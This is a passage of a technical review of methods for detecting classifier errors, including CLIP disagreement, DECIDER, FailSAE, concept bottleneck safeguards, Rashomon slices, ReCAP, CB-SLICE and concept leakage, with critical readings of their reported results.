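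This may not be the whole explanation. With only two classes, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two models is wrong. If the classifier made 249 errors per 1,000 images and CLIP made 193, flagging every disagreement would catch 56 more errors than it raised false alarms, however much the errors overlapped, and the MCC would be at least about 0.41. A value near zero means that CLIP was much less accurate on DECIDER's test images than the average of 80.7% suggests, or that the cross-entropy score and its threshold lost the information in CLIP's labels. The mix of backgrounds could explain the lower accuracy. The score could also be the problem, because CLIP's probabilities depend heavily on the constant that multiplies its similarities. Comparing the labels directly would have distinguished between these explanations.

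CLIP also fails as a checker on unfamiliar kinds of images. *ViLU* (2025), a study of error detection for vision-language models, reports that CLIP has a zero-shot accuracy of 35.8% on the EuroSAT satellite images. If a specialised classifier were right on 97% of them, CLIP would disagree with at least 63% of its correct labels. Changes in the images can cause the same problem with familiar classes. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under changes in brightness, so a camera at dusk could produce many false alarms even if the classifier remained accurate.

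On PACS, by contrast, simply flagging the images where CLIP and the classifier disagree would probably beat DECIDER. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* reports that CLIP ViT-B/32 labels 96.7% of those images correctly, and 82.1% in the worst group. A classifier trained only on photographs makes many mistakes on cartoons, and comparing its labels with CLIP's should expose most of them with few false alarms. DECIDER's MCC in that setting was at most 0.14. Its PIM was also trained only on photographs, while CLIP's training images came from all over the internet.

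The three methods therefore suit different situations:

| Method | Needed beforehand | Extra work per image | Most promising when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with CLIP | Class names | CLIP's image network | CLIP knows the classes and does not share the classifier's shortcut |
| DECIDER | Labelled training images, attribute lists, a labelled validation set | Most of a second classifier | CLIP is weak on the task, or the training data have a known skew |
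| Semantic heatmaps | Images for the map, a list of concepts, many labelled errors per class | One matrix multiplication | Computing power is very limited |

CLIP's accuracy alone is not enough to predict how well it will work as a checker. On RIVAL10 it is wrong on 1.2% of all images but on 11% of those that the ResNet18 mislabels, because some photographs are hard for any model. CLIP can therefore miss up to 18 of the ResNet18's 163 errors, whereas its 98.79% accuracy would suggest about 2 if the two models' errors were independent. Measuring this overlap requires labelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. At the ResNet18's error rate, 1,000 such images would contain about 33 errors, which is enough to tell a checker that catches 90% of errors from one that catches half.

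## Learning the concepts and the detector from past errors

A written vocabulary can miss the concept that misled the classifier. For example, a network might label a ship "automobile" because of the road beside it, but lists of ship parts and car parts may not include "road". The alternative is to search the model's activations for recurring patterns and train a detector on labelled examples of right and wrong predictions. *FailSAE*, by Ma, Liu and Zhu, does this for CLIP. It beat ORCA by a wide margin on a test that included damaged images. However, it needs many labelled failures, and human reviewers could match only a minority of its strongest features to a class.

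### From activations to features

The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP cuts a picture into small squares and represents each square as a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. Single numbers in a token rarely mean anything, because the network represents more patterns than it has numbers, so each number contributes to several patterns. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. Its encoder turns a token $z$ into a much longer vector $h$, and its decoder rebuilds the token from $h$:

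$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E^\top z), \qquad \hat{z} = W_D^\top h$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert \hat{z} - z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most entries of $h$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In FailSAE, $h$ has 49,152 entries, 64 for every number in the token. Each entry is called a feature, and its meaning is unknown until someone looks at the images that activate it most.

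To judge an image, FailSAE takes the tokens from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image network, computes $h$ for each and averages the results. It keeps the 300 largest averages and sets the rest to zero. A prediction head, an ordinary five-layer network, turns these values into probabilities for four outcomes: a correct prediction, an error on a clean image, an error on a corrupted image and an error on an attacked image.

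Averaging may lose small details. An image has about 200 tokens, so a "wheel" feature with an activation of 5 in four of them averages only 0.1. A background feature with an activation of 0.5 everywhere would rank well above it.

The head also doesn't receive CLIP's predicted label or the class names. ORCA checks whether the concepts in the image fit the label, whereas FailSAE learns which combinations of features tended to occur with errors in its training data. Adding a class to CLIP's list would change some of CLIP's predictions, and the detector would probably need retraining.

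### Training on labelled failures

Ma, Liu and Zhu train the system in three stages:

| Stage | What changes | Data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sparse autoencoder | ImageNet training images | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}$ |
| 2 | Prediction head | 5% of the failure training set | Cross-entropy on the four outcomes |
| 3 | Both together | Another 5% of that set | The sum of the two losses |

The third stage makes the features "failure-aware" by adjusting them to help separate errors from correct predictions while still reconstructing the tokens. For each image, the cross-entropy loss adjusts only the 300 features that the system kept.

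The failure set comes from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It contains clean images and versions with four corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation). It also contains images altered by two kinds of adversarial attack, one that makes tiny changes across the whole image and one that adds a visible patch. Any image that CLIP labels correctly counts as "correct", even if it is blurred or attacked. The training set is built from the datasets' training images, and the test set is built similarly from their validation images.

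With seven versions of each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, using five per cent of the data for each of stages 2 and 3 would require about 900,000 examples from ImageNet alone. The corrupted and attacked versions are easy to produce because each inherits the label of its original photograph, but someone still has to label the originals.

### Results on clean, corrupted and attacked images

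The main baseline is SuperMentor, from *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* (Han and Zhang, 2024). This separate vision transformer takes the same input image as the classifier and predicts whether the classifier will be wrong. During training, it also learns to reproduce the classifier's logits. When Han and Zhang left out this second task in similar detectors built on a ResNet50, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 errors fell from 64.9% to 59.3%. SSL is an older network that also predicts classifier errors. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95, in percent, for detecting errors of CLIP ViT-B/16.

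| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA-B | 85.2 / 52.5 | 74.8 / 74.8 | 59.3 / 92.1 |
| ORCA-R | 85.3 / 49.3 | 77.3 / 70.1 | 60.5 / 89.0 |
| SSL | 87.1 / 43.5 | 78.7 / 67.4 | 75.4 / 73.7 |
| SuperMentor | 91.7 / 38.6 | 80.6 / 61.6 | 77.6 / 70.4 |
| FailSAE | 93.9 / 32.0 | 85.6 / 55.5 | 81.4 / 64.6 |

FailSAE performs best throughout, and its lead over SuperMentor in AUROC is several times the variation between training runs. Its lead in identifying the type of failure is smaller. On ImageNet, it picks the correct one of the four outcomes for 73.0% of images, against 72.5% for SuperMentor. FailSAE's FPR95 of 64.6% is still high.

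ORCA-R's AUROC on ImageNet is about 20 points lower than the 80.9% that Nguyen and colleagues measured on ordinary ImageNet images with a slightly different CLIP. The attacks may explain much of the drop. They change the image so that its vector moves away from the text for the right class, and ORCA compares its concepts with that vector. An attack that moves the vector close to "automobile" probably also moves it close to "four wheels", in which case ORCA will accept the wrong label with high confidence. The published results don't separate clean, corrupted and attacked images, so they cannot confirm this. Ma, Liu and Zhu also don't specify whether they scored ORCA on its own labels or on CLIP's zero-shot labels, and the two sets of labels are wrong on different images.

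### How fair the comparison is

ORCA has no training stage and uses no examples of failure. The other three methods learn from labelled errors, and FailSAE learned from the same four corruptions and two attacks used in its test. The gap between 60.5% and 81.4% therefore mostly measures how much labelled failures help when the test failures resemble the training ones. It doesn't show that learned features are better than written concepts. A closer comparison would train a similar head on CLIP's similarities to ORCA's concept texts, using the same labelled failures.

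Mixing the three kinds of image also makes AUROC hard to interpret. As a made-up example, suppose CLIP mislabels 30% of 1,000 clean images and 90% of 1,000 attacked ones. A detector that gave every clean image one score and every attacked image a lower one would reach an AUROC of 81%, even though it could not tell right predictions from wrong ones within either group. FailSAE's head trains on labels that separate corrupted from attacked images, so training encourages it to detect traces of damage. Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of image would show how much of the result depends on these traces.

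Han and Zhang give separate results for SuperMentor. They compare it with a simple rule that accepts a prediction if its MSP exceeds 0.7. They average the share of right predictions accepted and the share of wrong predictions flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The figures below for corruptions and attacks are averages over four kinds of each.

| ImageNet images | ResNet50: MSP | ResNet50: SuperMentor | ViT: MSP | ViT: SuperMentor |
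|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.5% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 70.9% |
| Corrupted | 73.2% | 69.0% | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| Attacked | 56.1% | 71.6% | 49.1% | 74.0% |

SuperMentor wins overall only because it does much better on attacks. For a classifier that isn't under attack, the simple MSP rule would be the better choice, and it doesn't require training a second network. FailSAE's comparison leaves out MSP and its test also includes attacks, so its lead over SuperMentor doesn't show that it would beat MSP on ordinary errors.

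SuperMentor has had a harder test of generalisation. Han and Zhang trained it on a single kind of attack that makes very small changes to the pixels, which worked better than training on clean or corrupted images. It then scored about 70% on objects pasted onto unusual backgrounds and 62% on artistic renditions and sketches, none of which were in its training data. Both scores are well above chance, but Han and Zhang do not compare them with MSP. A similar test of FailSAE could leave one corruption or attack out of training and then measure how well it catches the resulting errors.

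### What the ablations show

| Version, AUROC on ImageNet | |
|---|---|
| Raw tokens, no sparse autoencoder | 64.6% |
| Without stage 3 | 70.2% |
| Without stage 2 | 77.4% |
| Full FailSAE | 81.4% |

The version without stage 3 is the most informative because it puts a trained head on top of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. It scores below both SSL and SuperMentor. Evidently, features not adjusted for failure detection are not enough to beat a network that works directly from the image. However, the comparison may exaggerate the effect of adjusting them, because removing stage 3 also removes half of the labelled failures, unless the head received extra data to compensate.

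Ma, Liu and Zhu conclude from the first row that sparse decomposition is essential. Size could also explain the result, because the version with raw tokens lacks the encoder's roughly 38 million weights, which stage 3 trains along with the head. An equally wide layer with random starting weights and no sparsity penalty would be a fairer control.

Keeping 300 features worked slightly better than keeping all of them, with a four-way accuracy of 73.0% against 72.1% on ImageNet. AUROC on ImageNet is clearly lower with other vision-language models, falling to 75.0% for CLIP ViT-B/32, 70.9% for the larger ViT-L/14 and 70.5% for SigLIP, a similar model from Google. Each model makes different errors, and some models' errors are probably harder to detect. But no published results compare FailSAE with other detectors on these models, so its lead over SuperMentor has been shown with only one version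 of CLIP.

### Whether the features are concepts

To find out what the features represent, Ma, Liu and Zhu ranked them by their average strength when active and had the top 5% reviewed by eye. A feature passed if the ten images that activated it most shared a theme consistent with one class, such as acoustic guitars or monarch butterflies.

| Features reviewed | Ordinary sparse autoencoder | FailSAE |
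|---|---|---|
| Top 5% (2,458 features) | 18.6% | 25.5% |
| Top 1% | 23.8% | 44.1% |

Training on failures made the features more class-specific, but about three quarters of the top 5% still didn't pass. The criterion may be too strict about class, since "stripes" or "snow" would be a good concept without belonging to a single class. It's lenient about weaker responses, because a feature can have ten matching top images and still respond to many different things at lower strength. The review also doesn't establish how many of the 300 features kept for a typical image have a clear meaning, which someone reading an explanation would need to know.

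Label entropy, which measures how many classes appear among a feature's top ten images, shows a similar result, falling from 2.60 to 1.96 on average. The unit must be bits, since the entropy for ten images cannot exceed 2.30 nats. The drop is roughly equivalent to going from six equally common classes to four.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) propose a stricter test. A language model guesses what a feature stands for from captions of the parts of five images and the feature's activation in each part. It then uses the guess to predict activations in other images, including random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so a feature that responds to guitars and also to unrelated things would score lower. Chiaburu and colleagues validated the score in a user study and found that it did not correlate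 with standard measures such as reconstruction error and the structure of the decoder. FailSAE's training barely changed the decoder's structure and raised reconstruction error from 0.0015 to 0.0019, but this finding suggests that neither measure is much evidence of whether people can understand the features.

### How the features change when CLIP is wrong

Ma, Liu and Zhu took the 1,000 features most often active in each group of images and used label entropy to divide them into class-specific and ambiguous features. Many of the ambiguous features relate to style.

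| Predictions | Class-specific | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 703 | 297 |
| Wrong, clean image | 586 | 414 |
| Wrong, corrupted image | 616 | 384 |
| Wrong, attacked image | 627 | 373 |

In one example, corruption removes a feature for the underside of a triumphal arch from the most active features for that class and adds one whose top images share only a style. This fits the idea that CLIP often fails because it hasn't detected anything distinctive in the image. However, the counts describe whole groups, and errors are probably concentrated in certain classes, so part of the shift could come from a different mix of classes. Stage 3 also trained these features to differ between right and wrong predictions. Repeating the count with the ordinary sparse autoencoder would show how much of the shift existed before that training.

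The ship by the road would be a different kind of error, because it could strongly activate features specific to the wrong class. A count that combines class-specific features across all classes would not reveal this error.

The detector can also help correct some errors. For attacks with a visible patch, the system covers one region of the image after another and looks for a position where the predicted chance of a correct label rises above 0.85. It then leaves that region covered and classifies the image again. This corrected 81.2% of the patch-attack failures on ImageNet. A second method switches off features associated with the wrong class and rebuilds the image's representation from the rest. It corrected a truck that CLIP had labelled "automobile", but Ma, Liu and Zhu give no success rate. No figures are reported for how often either method turns a correct label into a wrong one after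 a false alarm.

### Other detectors built on sparse features

Medical imaging provides better evidence that such detectors can work on new data. In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) study models that outline tumours in scans. They count an outline as a failure if it overlaps too little with the annotated one. Their detector uses sparse autoencoders, trained on six layers of the model, to extract 9,216 features. An ensemble of decision trees then learns from past failures which combinations of features signal a likely failure. After training on one collection of prostate scans, the detector reached an AUROC of 73.6% on another, while four confidence scores stayed between 48% and 53%.

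The baselines may have been unusually weak. The maximum probability had an AUROC of exactly 50.0% and an FPR95 of 100%, as would any score that was the same for every scan. That could easily happen when a model labels many thousands of pixels and at least one of them nearly always gets a probability close to 1.

Failed outlines activated fewer features than successful ones, and activated them more weakly. Two radiologists agreed with every feature label that Ma, Peng and colleagues showed them, but those features had already matched annotated anatomy in an automatic check. Some of the most predictive features had no meaning people could recognise. Replacing the decision trees with logistic regression, where each feature has a single fixed weight, lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for detecting failures from 63.5% to 59.2%. Someone who needs to explain each flag might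 accept that loss.

Researchers have also applied sparse features to related problems. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) selects the features that best separate clean images from attacked ones. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features associated with success and failure in 500 runs of a robot-control model.

Two OOD detectors are of particular interest because they need no labelled failures. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, compute the average feature vector for each ImageNet class and compare a new image with the average for its predicted class. They found that OOD images do activate the predicted class's main features, but more weakly and more evenly than real members of the class. Their score uses the proportions among these features. If $P$ holds the image's proportions and $Q$ the class's,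 it is

$$D(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

For a class whose three features have proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an image that activates them equally scores 0.24. An image with the right proportions but half the usual strength scores 0, so the score does not reflect the weaker overall activation that Oh and colleagues also observed.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average for the predicted class, averaged over several layers. GPT-5.5 also named the features and judged whether the most active ones fitted each image. The names fitted familiar images more often than out-of-distribution ones.

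Both scores depend on the predicted label, so they could serve as failure detectors without any change. They would combine ORCA's basic idea with features from the classifier itself, and would require only the classifier's own training set. Neither paper tests this use. With a vision transformer, Karmacharya and colleagues reached an AUROC of 98.6% on handwritten digits, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, but only 72.6% on SSB-Hard, a set of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. Confusions between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, are probably more like SSB-Hard, so the scores may detect them less well.

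## Classifiers that must decide through concepts

DECIDER and the semantic heatmaps check a label against concepts that the classifier did not use to choose it. A concept bottleneck model first estimates which concepts are present in the image and then computes the label from those estimates alone. A person can therefore check the concepts that produced the label against the image and correct any wrong estimates. ORCA also bases its labels on concepts, but it only ranks similarities and does not determine whether a particular concept is present, so it has no such estimates to correct.

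The model consists of a concept encoder $g$, which turns the image into a probability for each concept, and a label predictor $f$, which turns those probabilities into a label. Training requires images annotated with both concepts and labels. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, distinguish three ways to train the model. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the outputs of $g$ after $g$ has been trained. In joint training, $f$ and $g$ learn at the same time.

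### Misread concepts and wrong conclusions

A label can be wrong because the encoder misidentified a concept or because the label predictor computed the wrong label from correct concepts. Konforti and colleagues show both errors in a toy task where a model adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 3. In one group of images, the encoder classified a 3 on the right as a 2, so the label predictor added correctly but the model output 5 instead of 6. In another group, the encoder recognised both digits as 1, but the label predictor still gave the wrong sum. The researchers had coloured red 90% of the training images that showed two 1s, so the label predictor had been trained on few examples of that pair without the colour.

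Uncertainty about concepts can only help detect concepts that were predicted wrongly. When the error comes from the label predictor, every concept may be certain and correct, and a person who confirms them all will leave the label wrong. Such errors tend to occur when a combination of concepts is rare in training. In the CelebA face dataset, for example, about 1.5% of the men and 22% of the women have blond hair and no big nose, and the model tended to get these men wrong. A builder could count how often each combination occurs in the training data and flag the rare ones.

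The concept list may also be too short. If two classes share every concept on it, even a perfect label predictor has to guess.

### From doubtful concepts to a doubtful label

Suppose a label requires concepts A and B, and the encoder gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.55. If the two are independent, the label has a probability of 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.52. Rounding both concepts to "present" would make the label look certain. The label's probability rises to 0.95 if a person confirms B and falls to 0 if they reject it.

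Joren, Marx and Ustun (2024), in *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards*, generalise this calculation to $m$ concepts and any label predictor:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \in \{0,1\}^m} f(c) \prod_{k=1}^{m} p_k^{c_k} (1-p_k)^{1-c_k}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of concept $k$, $c$ is one possible combination of present and absent concepts, and $f(c)$ is the probability of the label for that combination. In the example, $f$ is 1 if both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, so only one term is left. Two concepts have four combinations, but 17 have 131,072, so for long lists of concepts Joren and colleagues suggest sampling combinations at random.

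The formula assumes that the concepts capture everything in the image that matters for the label, and that they are independent once the image is known. The second assumption fails if, for example, the same blur makes both A and B hard to see. This matters little in the example, because the true probability must be between 0.50 and 0.55 however A and B are related. If both concepts had a probability of 0.55, the formula would give 0.30, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.55.

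### Asking a person about one concept

Joren and colleagues call their method a conceptual safeguard. It uses this probability to decide when to abstain. For a yes-or-no label, it answers "yes" if the probability is above $1-\tau$, "no" if it is below $\tau$, and otherwise abstains. If the probabilities are calibrated, at least a fraction $1-\tau$ of its answers will be right.

When the safeguard abstains, it can ask a person whether a concept is present. It chooses the concept whose answer should move the label probability most:

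$$\text{Gain}(k) = p_k (1-p_k) \big( p(y \mid c_k = 1) - p(y \mid c_k = 0) \big)^2$$

The gain is 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.95², or 0.22, for B and 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.55², or 0.014, for A. With $\tau = 0.1$, either answer about B is enough to decide the label, whereas a question about A would probably leave the label's probability at 0.55. After each answer, the safeguard replaces the concept's probability with 1 or 0, recomputes the label's probability, and either predicts or abstains. The procedure ranks questions across all the images on which the model abstained, and stops when it has used up a fixed budget. Some questions can use more of the budget than others.

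Joren and colleagues use independent training because a label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs may learn to compensate for the encoder's recurring mistakes. Correcting a concept could then make the label worse.

They tested the method on two bird tasks with 112 concepts and two skin tasks with 17. The table gives coverage, the share of test images that receive an answer, at $\tau = 0.1$ and with a confirmation budget of 20%.

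| Task | Network without concepts | Plain bottleneck | Plain bottleneck, random questions | Safeguard, no questions | Safeguard, chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warbler | 100% | 74.0% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Flycatcher | 82.7% | 44.2% | 46.2% | 36.5% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 36.6% | 39.0% |

The well-chosen questions produce most of the gain on melanoma and flycatchers. On skin cancer, they add little at this threshold, but at $\tau = 0.15$ they raise coverage from 36.6% to 85.4%. Propagating uncertainty to the label lowers coverage on flycatchers when nobody answers questions. This may be an improvement if the plain bottleneck was overconfident, since equal thresholds don't guarantee equal accuracy. Joren and colleagues also plot accuracy against coverage and report that their method improves on the plain bottleneck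 overall.

The test sets are small. The percentages are consistent with 70 melanoma images and 52 flycatcher images, which would mean the safeguard answered on 51 of the melanoma images. An accuracy of 90% would allow about five errors on those 51, so the sample is too small to check the promised accuracy precisely.

The network without concepts also got no human help, so a fairer comparison would let people spend the same time labelling some of its images directly. The safeguard makes the most sense when concepts are easier to judge than labels. Joren and colleagues give the example of a volunteer who can see that a wing is red but could not identify a red-faced cormorant.

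The experiments simulate a person who is never wrong by replacing each confirmed concept with its annotated value. Suppose instead that the person is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" about B raises its probability from 0.55 to 0.92, and a "no" lowers it to 0.12. The label's probability is then 0.87 or 0.11, so with $\tau = 0.1$ the safeguard should still abstain in both cases. If it treated the answer as certain, it would assign a label with more confidence than the evidence supports.

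### Disagreement between equally good models

A single encoder can assign high confidence to a wrong concept prediction, and the formula then carries that error into its confidence estimate. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty by comparing several models. The Rashomon set contains all models that perform nearly as well as a reference model. A Rashomon slice is a small selection from that set, in this case ten bottleneck models trained to differ in their concept predictions. Feng and colleagues allowed label and concept accuracy to fall by about 1.5 percentage points each.

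The system answers if a large enough share of the models agree on a label. Otherwise, it has an expert check whether a concept is present and gives more weight to the models that predicted this correctly. Suppose six models predict melanoma, four predict a harmless mole, and the system requires 80% agreement. The expert confirms the presence of a concept to which each of the six had given a probability of 0.9 and each of the four 0.3. Each model's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the right answer, so melanoma's share of the vote rises from 60% to (6 × 0.9) / (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.3), or 82%, which is enough for the system to answer "melanoma".

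Unlike in a conceptual safeguard, the expert's answer here changes the weight given to each model but not the model's label, so it cannot lead to a label that none of the models had proposed. If all ten models make the same mistake, they agree fully and the system does not consult the expert.

The models therefore need to differ in more than their random starting points. For bobcats and leopards, which are easy to confuse, the average cosine similarity between the models' concept predictions was 0.16 in the slice and 0.85 among ten models trained from different starting points. In another test, Feng and colleagues flipped five of eight concepts related to tigers. Some models lost almost all their accuracy on tigers and others lost none, so the models evidently relied on different concepts.

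Feng and colleagues report that the slice abstains less often, requires fewer questions and makes fewer errors than either a single-model safeguard or ten ordinary models. But they tested abstention on only two classes, beavers in a set of animal photographs and dermatofibroma (a benign skin growth) in HAM10000, and they show the results only as curves. HAM10000 also has no human concept annotations. Its 139 concepts come from a GPT-4 list filtered with CLIP, so the "expert" in that test cannot have been a dermatologist.

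The ten models share one frozen network and differ in small added modules. Training them on the animal photographs took 2.8 GiB of memory, compared with 37 GiB for ten separate models, but needed about five times as many passes through the data. Each new image still has to go through the network once per model.

### Withholding doubtful concepts

A system can also abstain on single concepts. *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images, where a correct diagnosis may rest on findings that are not in the image. It runs the concept encoder several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) and withholds a concept if its predictions vary between runs by more than a limit set for that concept.

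| Dataset | Error among all concept predictions | Error among those kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrEaST (breast ultrasound) | 23.25% | 9.60% | 59.58% |
| DDR (retina photographs) | 18.32% | 10.99% | 70.36% |
| PH2 (skin lesions) | 20.62% | 13.70% | 84.38% |
| OAI (knee X-rays) | 6.80% | 2.38% | 79.82% |
| WBCatt (blood cells) | 8.23% | 2.74% | 75.86% |

The last column counts concept predictions, not images. On BrEaST, abstention withholds about 75% of the wrong concept predictions but also about 30% of the correct ones. Of the predictions it withholds, 43% are wrong. On PH2, it withholds only 44% of the wrong predictions. BrEaST has 256 images and seven concepts. If about a fifth of the images were used for testing, as is usual in the paper, the first row covers about 51 images and 357 concept predictions.

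ReCAP doesn't use all the concepts that remain. It looks at them one at a time, each time picking the one that should best separate the possible diagnoses, and stops when little doubt is left. It then prunes the explanation by deleting concepts whose removal barely changes the probabilities and leaves the diagnosis the same. Averaged over the five datasets, explanations contain 2.0 concepts and are free of misreadings for 84.7% of images. The strongest rival uses 4.7 concepts and reaches 65.4%. Among correct diagnoses, the share that rests on at least one misread concept falls from 27.1% to 9.6%. (The match with the 9.60% for BrEaST is a coincidence.)

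Short explanations have an advantage on this measure. If each concept has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an explanation with two concepts is free of errors 81% of the time, and one with five only 59%. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues accounted for this on the blood cells by comparing explanations of equal length. ReCAP stayed above 90% at every length from two to ten concepts while the other methods mostly declined, so its choice of concepts helps too.

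Pruning is a more doubtful source of improvement. On PH2, it raises the share of error-free explanations from 65.0% to 80.8% without changing any diagnosis. On BrEaST, the share rises from 68.0% to 73.3%, but one competing method reaches 72.2%, apparently without pruning. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that a deleted concept may have influenced which concepts the system looked at next. The explanation can therefore omit a misread concept that affected the search.

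ReCAP gives a diagnosis for every image, so it is not yet a failure detector for labels. An obvious extension would be to flag images for which the system is still too uncertain when it has no concepts left, but Nahiduzzaman and colleagues do not test this.

### Grouping past errors

CB-SLICE looks for patterns in errors that have already happened. It starts from validation images that a bottleneck model mislabelled and proceeds in three steps:

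1. For each concept, it calculates how much the label probabilities would change if the concept were set to present or absent. It keeps the most influential concepts for each class.
2. It clusters the images by their scores on these concepts. The clustering favours groups whose members share both the true concept values and the predicted ones, and therefore the same mistakes.
3. It describes each group by the concepts that do most to determine whether an image belongs to it.

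In one group of images from the Waterbirds dataset, the model labelled land birds as water birds. The encoder had wrongly classified them as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background alone does not explain these errors, because the model labels about 80% of land birds on water correctly.

Konforti and colleagues evaluated CB-SLICE on datasets with known problem groups, such as water birds on land. They took the ten most typical images from the discovered group that best matched a known one and measured what share belonged to the known group. With joint training, the share was 83% on Waterbirds, 84% on CelebA and 91% on a set of cats and dogs. The best competing methods reached 62%, 64% and 86%. With sequential training, CB-SLICE did about as well as the best competing method on cats and dogs.

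The concept lists in these tests included the attributes behind the known problems, such as the background in Waterbirds. A list without them would probably give vaguer groups. Konforti and colleagues warn that incomplete concepts may weaken the method.

The method needs true labels to find errors, so it cannot detect whether a new, unlabelled image is misclassified. Its output helps a builder decide what data to collect or which concept to repair. One could assign a new image to the nearest error group and flag it, but correctly classified images, such as most land birds on water, may resemble that group just as closely. To turn the groups into a detector, a builder would first have to count how many correctly classified validation images fall into each one.

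### Concepts that carry more than their names

All these methods assume that a concept value means what its name implies. Leakage breaks this assumption. Suppose every image shows either a bird or a plane, both of which have wings. The encoder gives "wings" a probability of 0.9 for birds and 0.8 for planes. Both predictions are correct, but the label predictor can separate the classes using this number alone. An explanation that reads "bird, because it has wings" would be false even though the bird does have wings.

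Joint training can encourage such codes because the encoder learns from errors in both the label and the concepts. In an example from Debole and colleagues, the concept "young" encodes the name of a basketball team and so helps to predict "male". They note that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly hurt performance.

Researchers first demonstrated the problem in 2021, when they showed that an encoder can predict concepts accurately without relying only on features specific to those concepts, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Mahinpei and colleagues followed up on this work. A simple test, which Debole and colleagues trace to this line of research, restricts the model to concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. Any accuracy above chance must then come from something other than the concepts' meaning.

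Newer work measures how much leaks. Two widely used scores come from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). Concept-task leakage compares the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ with the true one, $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If birds and planes are equally common, the score is 1 because the predicted value of "wings" fully determines the label, while the true value gives no information about it. Inter-concept leakage applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. It is positive if two predicted concepts share more information than the true ones do, for instance because the encoder uses the same road to predict both "wheels" and "metallic".

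*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concept-task scores of 0.052 for a plain bottleneck model, 0.098 for one that represents each concept as a vector, and 0.108 for one that represents concepts as probability distributions. A fourth model, ECBM, scores 0.002 even though it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so a low score does not prove that the concepts explain the label. The figures come from a single training run.

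Feng and colleagues found that pushing models towards different concept predictions, as the Rashomon slice does, did not increase leakage on the animal photographs. The average leakage score was slightly lower with the push (0.157) than without it (0.184).

Debole and colleagues measure leakage across the whole bottleneck. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, from weakest to strongest. As they add concepts in that order, they compare how well the predicted and the true values reveal the label. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory. The measure followed the expected trends, but mostly on synthetic data, and its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

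Leakage affects the methods in this section to different degrees. In a conceptual safeguard, the label predictor is trained on true zeros and ones, so it can't learn to use class information hidden in fractional concept scores. ReCAP passes only "present" or "absent" to the part that makes the diagnosis. It also hides abstentions from that part, which could otherwise learn that a withheld concept tends to mean melanoma. But rounding doesn't remove all leakage, since an encoder with many concepts can still make mistakes that depend on the class. ReCAP's reliability measure wouldn't reveal leakage, because it counts a concept as correct whenever it matches the annotation.

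The simplest remedies for leakage are independent training and rounded values. Another is to avoid any side channel, a direct path from the image to the label predictor that bypasses the concepts. Researchers have also proposed designs such as GlanceNets (2022), described in the paper's title as leak-proof, and a tree-based method for inspecting and controlling leakage (2024). Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy if the concept list is incomplete, because the leaked information may separate classes that the listed concepts can't.

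A builder with concept annotations can run a quick check by feeding the label predictor the true concept values on a validation set. The labels should be at least as accurate as those from predicted concepts. If accuracy drops, the label predictor has been relying on something in the encoder's outputs other than the concepts, and a person who corrects a concept may make the label worse.

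## Comparison with confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors

ORCA, DECIDER and FailSAE each beat most baselines in their own papers, but the tests differ too much to rank the three. ORCA scores its own labels, DECIDER's results cover a single threshold, and FailSAE trained on the same kinds of failure that appeared in its test. Researchers have compared ordinary confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors more strictly, and in most of those comparisons the newer methods failed to beat maximum softmax probability (MSP). A concept-based detector takes more work to build than MSP, so it should have to pass the same kind of test.

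### What a fair test keeps fixed

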